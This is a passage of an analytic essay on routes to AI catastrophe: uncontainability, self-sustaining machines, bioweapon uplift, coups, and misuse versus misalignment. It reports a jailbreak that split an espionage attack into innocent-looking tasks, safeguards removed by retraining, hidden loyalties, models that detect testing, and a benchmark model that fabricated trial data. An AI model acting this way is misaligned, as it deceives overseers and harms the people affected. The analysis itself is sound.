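He also offers the paradox that an AI ordered to disobey cannot obey without disobeying. This proves that no system can carry out every possible order, but people don't need one that can. A soldier cannot obey the order "disobey this order" either, but he can still stop when someone tells him to.

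A more serious argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run forever. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, uses this result to show that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever harm humans. If such a checker existed, someone could add to a harmless program an instruction to harm humans as soon as it finishes. The checker would then reveal whether the original program ever finishes, which Turing proved to be impossible in general.

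The proof is sound, but it applies only to a checker that must work on *every* program. Engineers need to check only the system they plan to use, and they can design it to be easy to check. They have already proved important properties of particular programs, including the core of an operating system. Nobody knows how to do this for a large neural network, and "harm" is much harder to define than a software fault. These are good reasons to doubt that engineers will manage it soon, but they don't prove it impossible.

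Yampolskiy's claim about *indefinite* control also assumes that safety will not keep improving fast enough to prevent eventual failure. This is plausible if AI keeps getting more capable, but it has not been proved. As with oversight over thousands of years, eventual failure is nearly certain if the yearly risk stays the same. But if the risk were one in a thousand in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk over all future time would be less than one in 500. Even if he is right about control, coordinated restraint would prevent extinction by this route if it stopped everyone from building a superintelligence.

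### Machines that sustain themselves

Forrest Landry, an independent philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argue that machines able to maintain and reproduce themselves without people would eventually make the Earth unliveable for humans, whatever goals the machines had. They call this process "substrate-needs convergence" because the machines' needs depend on the material they are made of. Ellen presents the argument in *The Control Problem* (2023).

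Landry and Ellen argue that self-sustaining machines would, over a long enough time, change the environment in ways that suit machines, and that people would die as a result. The machines would have to keep replacing worn parts, and the replacements would vary. Parts and processes that changed their surroundings in ways that helped them last or multiply would become more common, even if no one had designed them to. Machines also work best in different conditions from people. Making chips requires extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and water and oxygen corrode many components.

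An AI that cared about humans could try to correct this. Landry and Ellen think it would fail because it would have to detect, predict and reverse the effects of all its parts on the whole environment, and no control system could keep up with that complexity. Their conclusion depends most on this step, but they have no proof of it that other researchers have accepted. A control system doesn't have to track everything. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without modelling each molecule of air, and an AI might keep the atmosphere breathable by measuring a few gases and shutting down factories that changed them too much. It could also compare each new part with a stored design and destroy any that differed, which would leave less variation for selection to act on.

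Such machines would plausibly wear out, vary and need different conditions from people. But Landry and Ellen also have to assume that the changes would become lethal to people as they accumulated, that no correction would work for long enough, and that the machines would not do their dirtiest work in space. They say this would happen "eventually", which leaves a great deal of time in which people or AI might find a remedy.

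People would have to show restraint before the machines could do without them. If humans still made some essential component, they could stop supplying it. This kind of dependence also protects humans in Lo and Zhao's model. The argument would therefore no longer hold if people agreed not to build fully self-sustaining machines. Such an agreement could still allow very capable AI, as long as the machines needed people to keep them running.

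## The human-use argument, premise by premise

Machines that still needed people to keep them running could do terrible harm if those people ordered it. The human-use argument is about such orders. Its defenders usually state it informally, but it needs four premises:

1. AI will give some of the people who direct it the means of mass destruction or of total control over others.
2. At least one of those people will be murderous, ambitious or careless enough to use those means.
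3. Defences and institutions will fail to stop the harm.
4. The harm will be permanent, leaving humanity extinct or otherwise disempowered.

None of these premises concerns the AI's own goals. The argument requires AI that is capable and obedient, so someone who thinks alignment will be easy can reject the takeover argument and still expect a catastrophe. But if AI systems reliably refused orders to cause one, whoever gave them, nobody would have the means and the first premise would be false.

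A single user is enough to make the second premise true. The fourth is much harder to satisfy, since humanity has survived every massacre, plague and tyranny in its history. A terrorist cell, a government at war and a would-be dictator would also face different difficulties, so one estimate for all three would mean little.

### Is the danger the user or the power?

Michael Huemer, who holds that AI has no desires, argues in his 2025 paper *I, for One, Welcome Our Robot Overlords* that the danger comes from the people who use it. Some people already want to rule or kill others, and AI could help them do it. Even if AI does have desires, those people are no less dangerous.

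Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers the choice between the two dangers a distraction. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks the fundamental problem is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would confer, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines". He worries that people who find rogue machines implausible then dismiss existential risk altogether.

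Nielsen's argument rests on what Bostrom called the vulnerable world hypothesis, which says that some cheap and easily made technology could kill most or all of humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" and admits that nobody knows of one. His candidates include an engineered virus and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them. Another candidate is a simple nuclear bomb, which would not end humanity by itself but could start a larger war. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a bomb but did not want to describe it because it was so simple. The shortage of nuclear material may be all that has stopped people from building one.

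A superintelligence might find a recipe that human scientists would have taken centuries to discover, and could help untrained people follow it. Developers can train AI to refuse, but Nielsen expects refusal to be unstable. He argues that unrestricted systems will be easier to build, because understanding the world is a clear goal, while people will always disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Armies are unlikely to accept limits on what their systems can work out. He also cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful about pandemic viruses.

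Societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear, and Nielsen accepts that this has worked for thousands of inventions. He doubts it will work if the danger arrives suddenly. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the weakest part of this argument, because there is little evidence either way. Nielsen thinks it is probably true, but says an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely. Neither could prove his case to the other. The knowledge that helps an attacker may also help defenders, and if every recipe for ruin came with an equally cheap remedy, the world would not be vulnerable. As Nielsen points out, nothing guarantees this balance, but attackers aren't certain to have the advantage either.

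Nielsen also objects when people summarise his view as a worry about misuse, because he does not deny that machines might escape control. But power does harm only when someone or something uses it, so an estimate of the risk still needs a premise about the motives of whoever or whatever holds it. The evidence about human motives is much better than the evidence about machine motives.

### The arithmetic of many users

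Suppose 1,000 people or groups have an AI that would let them cause a catastrophe, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in any given year. If their chances are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.9999 to the thousandth power, or about 90 per cent. That leaves about a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year, and about 63 per cent over ten years. If only five people or groups have the AI, the risk is 0.05 per cent a year and 0.5 per cent over ten years.

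Each of the thousand is very unlikely to do anything terrible, but the danger comes from their number. This is why some people at AI companies worry about selling powerful models to everyone. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* includes Amodei's warning that if many malicious people have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

Real users would not be independent. A test that catches one plot may catch many similar ones, and a method published online helps every plotter at once. The first catastrophe would also change the figures for later years, because governments would restrict access.

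The comparison with five users is also misleading because the few who keep access are likely to be governments and large companies, which may have little interest in releasing a plague but much more in ruling. If each of the five had a 1 per cent chance per year of seizing power permanently, the combined risk would be about 5 per cent a year, a hundred times the risk of mass murder by five users in the first example. Restricting access reduces the total danger only if something also restrains those who keep it.

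### Why mass murder is rare

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, argues in Transformer that terrorism is rare because most people don't want to do it and are busy with other things. The few who do want to kill on a large scale rarely have the scientific training and resources to build a biological weapon. In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, says lack of expertise is a major reason past attempts failed. An AI that supplied this expertise would remove one of the main things protecting everyone else.

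The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both motive and skill. Nielsen recounts that it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders predicted a nuclear war that would destroy most of humanity, and after failing to win political power in 1990, they tried to bring about the apocalypse themselves. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought an Australian sheep station to look for uranium. The historian Charles Townshend writes that police raids found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult released sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to the Irish Times (2026).

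Aum is good evidence that an organised group can want mass death. It is also evidence that money, trained staff and years of work may not be enough to cause it. Whether AI would have made the difference depends on where such groups go wrong, because a chatbot can correct a mistaken plan more easily than it can correct clumsy laboratory work.

Violent groups already use ordinary AI tools. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research, published in July 2026, on militants of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. The militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices, although AI developers prohibit using their tools for terrorism. This supports the claim that people with the motive will get access to AI, but explosives of this kind could not end humanity.

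### The laboratory trial

The best direct evidence on whether AI gives novices the skills to make a virus comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience who worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory without a teacher. Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a type of virus that researchers use in gene therapy.

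Seventy-seven people, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools on their computers.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the group without AI. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help with some of the work, since 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

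The trial was too small to rule out a considerable benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When the researchers combined the results for all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So mid-2025 AI models probably did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but they may have helped.

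A real attacker would face difficulties that the participants did not. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, and nobody had to combine the steps into one project or turn the product into a weapon. But an attacker could also have more time, more practice with AI and better models than the participants had. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

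People often attribute such results to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill a person learns by doing and cannot easily put into words. The trial's records suggest that bad advice from the models was also a cause. SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". This makes the result less reassuring about the future, because later models may give better advice even if they don't improve a novice's practical skill.

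### What later models can do

Scores on written tests have risen quickly. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent in April 2025, as TIME reported, and by May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. Teams of the best human virologists score about the same.

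AI also helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

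The models in that experiment also dated from 2025, so it doesn't provide direct evidence about newer ones. But Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. The novices were not getting all the help the models could give, and a more experienced user, or one with a model that took more initiative, might get more.

The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, concludes that AI so far helps mainly with digital work and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier. It also describes an opposing analysis, according to which people overstate the importance of tacit knowledge and current models can accurately guide a user through reconstructing live poliovirus. A novice could still fail to follow accurate guidance, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory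 trial of novices using 2026 models.

Robots might eventually do the manual lab work. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a program written by an OpenAI model directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. AI has also designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those genomes worked. No published study has reported a laboratory-confirmed case of AI designing a new virus that infects people.

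How much anyone gains from AI depends on what they already have. Chan and colleagues expect a person acting alone to get information and help with mistakes but still lack practical skill. An organised group can divide the work among people with different skills, so it can do more with the same information. States gain less in proportion because they already have experts, though even a modest improvement could matter a lot in a large weapons programme. A group with Aum's resources is therefore more worrying than a lone novice, but the trial did not study such groups.

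### Defences against a biological attack

An attacker has to get past several defences. AI companies can refuse requests and watch for suspicious accounts, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, and health services can detect and contain an outbreak. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which Homeland Security Newswire says drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

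RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends several layers. If there were four layers and each stopped 80 per cent of the plots that reached it, only one plot in 625 would get through. But the layers can fail together. An employee with a legitimate reason to order dangerous material may already have the training, equipment and approval that the safeguards check for. Chan and colleagues treat such insiders as a distinct risk for this reason.

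AI may also weaken some of the layers. Many DNA checks look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI could help design sequences that do the same thing but look different. Safeguards inside a model are hard to maintain once anyone can download and retrain it. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability by training it further. In a detailed assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools, 61.5 per cent of those the assessors considered potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

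The third premise is therefore uncertain for small groups. Attackers need only one success, but defenders can learn from failed attempts, and most of the defensive measures also work against natural diseases. Defence would be hardest if one AI model became able to help with every stage of an attack before laboratories, DNA companies and hospitals could adapt.

### War between states

Nine governments have nuclear weapons and could already kill millions of people without AI. AI adds to this danger if it makes them more likely to fight or less able to stop fighting.

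It could do this by upsetting deterrence. Suppose a government expects that in two years its rival's AI will be able to locate all of the government's missile submarines, after which a surprise attack might destroy its ability to retaliate. The government then has a reason to strike first, even if neither side wants a war. The expectation could have this effect even if it was wrong.

Automation could also leave people too little time to think. Nielsen mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped cause American markets to lose more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Unlike trades on a stock exchange, a missile strike can't be cancelled afterwards. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were coming. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles.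 An automated system might have reached the same conclusion, but only if its training or its designers had prepared it for such a case.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, also reduce the number of people a government needs. Like automated police, a swarm of drones would fire on civilians if ordered to, unless its makers had built it to refuse. A government may also find it easier to start a war if it will lose machines instead of its own young people. But enemies can shoot down drones, jam their signals or bomb the factories that make them, so having drones does not guarantee victory.

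The clearest public case of a state using AI agents against others is an espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation, while the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. To get past its safeguards, the operators divided the attack into tasks that looked innocent and told the model it was working for a security company testing its clients' defences.

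The campaign did not require a misaligned AI. The model did what its users asked because they had lied about the purpose. It sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, and Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign and closed the accounts. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to check its claims. If they are accurate, the campaign supports the claim that AI lets a few people do work that used to take many. It is weaker evidence that defences will fail, since they partly worked, though a state that trained its own model would not have a foreign company watching how it was used.

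Spying does far less harm than a war that ends humanity. The RAND study of extinction found that even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They might rebuild. The harm would be permanent if civilisation never recovered from the war, or if the winner ruled everyone else indefinitely.

### AI-enabled power grabs

Taking over a country has always required many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders and engineers have to keep the electricity on. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, after commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

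In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a person who commands those systems no longer needs people who might refuse orders. Davidson and his colleagues consider heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies as possible culprits.

A leader could do this openly by replacing staff with AI that is loyal to the leader personally. For example, a president who had automated most of the army and the police and then lost an election could order the machines to arrest the winner. In the past, generals would have had to decide whether to help the president stay in office, but now they would have nobody to command. Each step of the automation might have looked like an ordinary purchase of better equipment.

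Loyalty could also be secret. Someone with enough access at an AI company might train a model to serve one person while appearing to serve its users. If the company then used that model to help build its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them. A government might buy those systems for its army and discover the problem only during a coup. A few conspirators could prepare all this inside a company without first persuading thousands of soldiers.

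Davidson and his colleagues also worry about exclusive access. If AI speeds up AI research, one company or government project could have far better systems than anyone else for a time. A few people there could set huge numbers of copies of these systems to work on hacking, weapons design, propaganda and political strategy. Outsiders who did not know what the systems could do would have little chance to prepare.

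The second premise is easy to accept for this route. Many people have tried to seize power, and some have been willing to kill millions to keep it. Nielsen considers the desire to dominate a strong human instinct. The first premise is more doubtful, because replacing an army requires AI far more reliable than today's, and usually many robots. A group with exclusive access to such AI might need fewer robots if it could disable its opponents' weapons or persuade enough people to support it.

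Several safeguards could keep a power grab from succeeding. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power and let independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. Legislatures, courts and rival companies could have access to systems as good as the executive's. An army could buy AI from several developers, so that no single conspiracy controlled all of it. These measures would have to be in place before the attempt, because a president who already commanded an obedient army could ignore a court order to give up his AI, much as past dictators ignored constitutions.

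### How long could a dictatorship last?

To disempower humanity, the leader of a successful coup in one country would also have to subdue or outlast every other government, most of which would have AI of their own. This is more plausible if one group has a very large lead in AI than if several countries are close behind.

The regime would also have to last. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, when the army changed sides, when crowds forced the ruler out, or when foreign armies invaded. An automated army would not change sides and might easily control crowds. If one regime ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign armies. The ruler would still die unless medicine advanced a great deal, and the heirs might quarrel. But obedient AI could keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions.

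Even a very stable regime could eventually fall. If it had a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 24,000 of lasting five hundred years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk must stay below about 0.07 per cent. AI might make a regime that stable by preventing every kind of organised opposition, but this is the weakest step in the argument for permanent subjugation by people, because no known regime has come close to such stability.

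Even so, a dictatorship lasting several centuries would be a catastrophe for everyone who lived under it. It could also lead to permanent disempowerment if its rulers killed most of the population or gave AI so much control that nobody could take it back.

### Who would want everyone dead?

The argument is weakest when its conclusion is extinction, because most killers want somebody to survive. A terrorist with political demands needs a government to meet them, and a racist murderer wants his own group to inherit the land. Even Aum's leaders expected their followers to be an elect who would be saved, so an attack that left no survivors would have defeated their purpose.

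Some people want the world to end, and Nielsen thinks they are more common than one might assume. He adds that many of them have serious mental illnesses and are not especially competent. AI could make up for some of that incompetence, but to cause extinction, such a person would need to obtain the AI, get past the defences and kill even those who had taken shelter.

This makes a large difference to the estimate for small groups. In the example with 1,000 actors, the chance of a catastrophe was about 10 per cent a year. Suppose that one in a hundred of those catastrophes is caused by someone who wants to kill everyone, and that one in ten of those attacks succeeds. The risk of extinction is then about one in 10,000 a year. If nothing changed over a century, the risk of extinction would be about 1 per cent, and at least one catastrophe would be practically certain.

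Rulers have even less reason to cause extinction, because they want to live. AI could end their need for subjects, and a ruler as ruthless as the elite Kaczynski imagined might then kill those who resisted or let most of the population starve. Nielsen points out that colonial powers often destroyed indigenous peoples out of indifference, because those peoples were in the way. But the ruler's family and allies would survive, and a ruler who enjoys dominating people would need some of them alive. A power grab therefore leads more naturally to subjugation or mass death than to extinction.

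A careless person can kill people without wanting anyone dead. Until recently, scientists were working on basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity. Many of them recognized the danger in time, abandoned the work, and published a warning that mirror bacteria might spread unchecked and cause mass extinctions. A future user with a much more capable AI could finish a similar project in weeks, before other scientists had heard of it.

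## When the agent and the wielder cannot be separated

A scientist who asks an AI to make mirror bacteria has chosen to do something dangerous. Suppose another scientist asks only for a drug that stays in the body longer. Mirror-image molecules break down slowly, so the AI hires a laboratory to grow mirror bacteria that produce the drug, and some escape. The second scientist never wanted the bacteria, and the AI was only trying to deliver the drug. She was arguably careless and the AI was arguably misaligned, so the case could support either the human-use argument or the takeover argument.

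Delegation made it hard to separate the agent from the wielder long before AI. In 1170 four knights killed Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, after hearing King Henry II of England rage against him. Henry denied having ordered the murder. The less a person specifies, the more the delegate has to decide, and people now give AI agents whole tasks that take hours or days.

### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

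Safety researchers usually separate *misuse* of AI by people from *misalignment*. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed dropping this distinction, mainly because misusing an agent mostly consists of telling it to do something on its own. From then on, an AI that somebody told to break into a bank's computers behaves much like one that decided to do it by itself. Ngo suspects that how the behavior started isn't what matters most.

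He also argues that engineers need similar tools for both problems. Systems that monitor for suspicious users and for suspicious AI behaviour can share much of their machinery. A saboteur might train a hidden trigger into a model, and a misaligned model might wait for a good moment to change sides. In both cases, engineers have to look for rare situations in which the model suddenly acts differently. A "jailbreak", a message that gets a model to ignore its safety training, usually comes from a person, but another AI could also send one.

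Ngo thinks a group's size and position matter more for governments than whether a human or a machine leads it. People often discuss the risk that terrorists might make biological weapons with freely downloadable AI, which is a reason to restrict downloads. But armies have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and they will have powerful AI whatever the rules on downloads. Someone who worries mainly about armies might therefore want more open release, so that defenders have good AI too. Size and position also matter for misaligned AI, since a rogue system on one server in the Bahamas is a much smaller problem than the same system running throughout an army.

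Ngo's replacement is the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. The humans or the AI may be in charge, or nobody may know which is. The concept describes a coup well but fits other catastrophes badly, because a person who wants everyone dead, or a scientist who wants a better drug, isn't necessarily after power.

### The case for keeping it

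Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain that Google DeepMind treats misuse and misalignment separately because which precautions work depends on who has the bad intent. In misuse, the user intends harm that the developer doesn't want, while in misalignment the AI knowingly causes such harm, with "knowingly" used in a broad sense that doesn't require consciousness. They accept that the categories overlap, since a misaligned AI might, for example, recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself. In such cases, they would combine the precautions against both.

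To prevent misuse, a company can vet its customers, reserve the most dangerous abilities for approved customers and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Vetting customers doesn't help if the AI itself has the harmful aim. The company then has to treat its own model like an employee who may be a spy, limiting what it can access and checking what it does.

The distinction is most useful after an alarm. Suppose a monitoring system catches a model sending a virus design to a laboratory. If a customer asked for this, the company can close the account and report the customer. If nobody asked, closing the account achieves little, because every other copy of the model may have the same tendency. The company may have to withdraw the model and can't safely use it to investigate. METR's investigators had this problem when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of an attack it had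 taken part in.

Testing for misuse also differs from testing for misalignment. A company can test its defences against misuse by having its own experts try to get past them. If the experts fail despite their advantages, most outsiders probably will too, although Shah and colleagues warn that a real attacker may try much harder. But a misaligned model might pass any number of tests because it can detect that it is being tested.

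Their definition of misuse has a gap because it requires the user to go against the developer. If the head of an AI company orders its model to help him seize the government, and the model obeys, the case is neither misuse nor misalignment as they define them, though it is exactly what Davidson and his colleagues fear. Ngo is right that the two labels are a poor way to sort cases and that one monitoring system can watch for both, but whoever has to respond still needs to know where the harmful aim came from.

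### Three questions for mixed cases

It helps to ask who chose the goal, who chose the means, and who could have stopped the catastrophe, instead of giving it a single label.

| Case | Who chose the goal? | Who chose the means? | Who could have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obedient AI makes a weapon for terrorists | The terrorists | The AI, within a plan they approved | The terrorists, until they used it; the developer, if it noticed |
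| An AI commits a crime nobody requested to meet a legitimate target | The employer | The AI | The employer, if anyone was checking |
| A president stages a coup with loyal AI | The president | The president and the AI | The president; before the coup, also the legislature and the AI's suppliers |
| A president stages a coup with AI that has goals of its own | The president chose the coup, but the AI has a further goal | Both, though the AI may hide part of its plan | The president at first, and later perhaps nobody |
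| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI, which set the exercises | The agents | OpenAI, if it had noticed in time |

People are responsible for almost everything in the table if only goals count, but AI has a part in the means in every case. Even the obedient weapon-maker works out most of the details. For the claim that humanity will permanently lose control, the most important question is whether people can still stop the AI. OpenAI could still end its agents' runs, so the agents had not taken control from anyone, however badly they behaved.

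A coup carried out by an AI loyal to the president might look identical, on the day, to one carried out by an AI with its own long-term goals. In both, machines arrest the winner of the election and close the courts with the president's approval. The difference appears only when he gives an order that conflicts with the AI's own goals. A loyal AI would obey and he would rule as dictator, but the other would refuse, and he would be under its control like everyone else. He may have no way of knowing beforehand which kind he has, because an AI with long-term goals would have good reason to obey him for as long as it needed him.

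Both arguments correctly describe part of the second coup. The AI wouldn't have had an army without the president's ambition, and he would have kept control of the AI if it hadn't had a goal of its own. Simply adding the two risks together would count such cases twice. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in which AI pursues its own goals is 10 per cent, the chance of one that people deliberately start is 8 per cent, and both figures include the same 3 percentage points for cases like this coup. The total risk is then 15 per cent, not 18.

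Researchers have some evidence about crimes that nobody asked an AI to commit. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated office jobs in which breaking a rule would help to meet a target. In one, an AI recruits patients for a clinical trial that may close unless the AI invites at least 50. It may invite only patients who meet the medical criteria, and only 30 of the 55 do. One model, Minimax-M2.7, decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' test results were typing errors and replaced them with invented results that qualified.

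Each job came in two versions, one in which the models were told to produce the result and one in which they were told only how much depended on it. The rate at which models broke ethical, legal or safety rules ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. Averaged over the 12 models, it was about 33 per cent in the first version and 29 per cent in the second, so the choice of model mattered far more than the employer's wording. A panel of AI models judged the runs, and the researchers had deliberately left loopholes, so the figures don't show how often this happens in real offices. But some models later judged their own actions unethical, which makes it less likely that they had misunderstood the rules.

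An employer who demands a result and doesn't ask how it was achieved is in much the same position as Henry II. The employer didn't choose the crime, but he created the pressure that led to it and could have checked how the work was done.

Sometimes no individual could have stopped the outcome. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a businessman, Bob, who can buy an AI that plans strategy. It will make his firm thrive, but he suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys it anyway, as people buy petrol cars despite climate change. Eventually the systems use all the resources in the universe to keep 21st-century businesses nominally successful. Grace says Bob and the AI "chose it together", because Bob knowingly chose this future and it matched the AI's goals. If Bob had refused, his competitors would still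 have bought the system, so preventing the outcome would have required a law or an agreement, as with gradual disempowerment.

### Other ways to classify the dangers

Bob's case is hard to describe as either an accident or misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed adding a third category, *structure*, which Vold and Harris also use. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that talking about accidents and misuse focuses attention on the last step before the harm, such as a person pressing the button or a machine failing. Both terms suggest that changing one person's behaviour or one system could have prevented the harm. A risk is structural if it would stay about the same after any such change.

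Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the view, which historians dispute, that railways helped cause the First World War. Armies could mobilise quickly only by following interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide fast and could not easily mobilise halfway. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

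Negligence is also hard to classify as either accident or misuse. In a discussion of David Krueger's forum post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant takes him to mean that much of the risk may come from events nobody intends but somebody negligently allows. Another replies that "accident" needn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The word matters mainly if it discourages people from asking what the company knew.

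*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only futures in which all or almost all humans are killed. It sorts them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, an institution, a few individuals or an AI. It counts a killing as intentional even if the killers meant to spare most people. In one of its stories, a robotics company at war with governments releases a plague and keeps the vaccine for its staff as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies.

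Every such future fits at least one of their five categories, so the list is useful for checking for overlooked dangers. If a future fits several, they suggest using the earliest category, and AI comes last. So if a president and his AI both meant to kill, the deaths would be classified under the state, and the classification would not record the AI's part. The scheme also puts an AI that kills people as a side effect in the same category as an economy that slowly stops growing food for them. An aligned AI might prevent only the first of these.

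*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how safeguards might fail, distinguishes harm driven by an AI's own decisions, harm that AI enables a user to do, and "sociotechnical" harm, which arises from the way people, institutions and machines work together. These categories can overlap. For example, an AI's developer may assume that the customer is checking it, while the customer assumes that the developer is. Dividing responsibility can also make a system safer, provided everyone knows what they must check and has the power to stop the system.

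The Sienickis want separate evidence for every step between the first failure and a permanent catastrophe. For example, proof that an AI can attack a power station isn't proof that the damage would spread, that nobody could intervene, or that the survivors could never rebuild. Examining each step separately is more useful than a label because it shows where people could intervene, but it doesn't give a probability for any of the three kinds of harm.

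### "People are the problem, therefore AI is not"

If people are involved in every one of these cases, it may seem that they are the real danger and that rogue AI is a distraction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this line of thought from newspapers and interviews as the "argument from human frailty". By frailty they mean ordinary human limits and faults, such as ignorance, bias, selfishness and recklessness, in the people who design, use or regulate AI. Slightly simplified, the premises are:

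1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can minimise the risk by minimising the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. If they can minimise the risk by doing something they already have good reasons to do, there is little need to spend much on the danger of AI takeover in particular.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on it. The argument is valid, but most of its premises are doubtful.

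Swoboda and colleagues challenge the claim that frailty is always involved by imagining researchers who work separately and behave sensibly, but whose results turn out to be dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is itself a kind of frailty. This saves the premise but makes it trivial, because every technological disaster would then involve frailty if traced back far enough. The technology itself would still need to be studied, just as engineers have to study steel even if all bridges collapse because of human failings.

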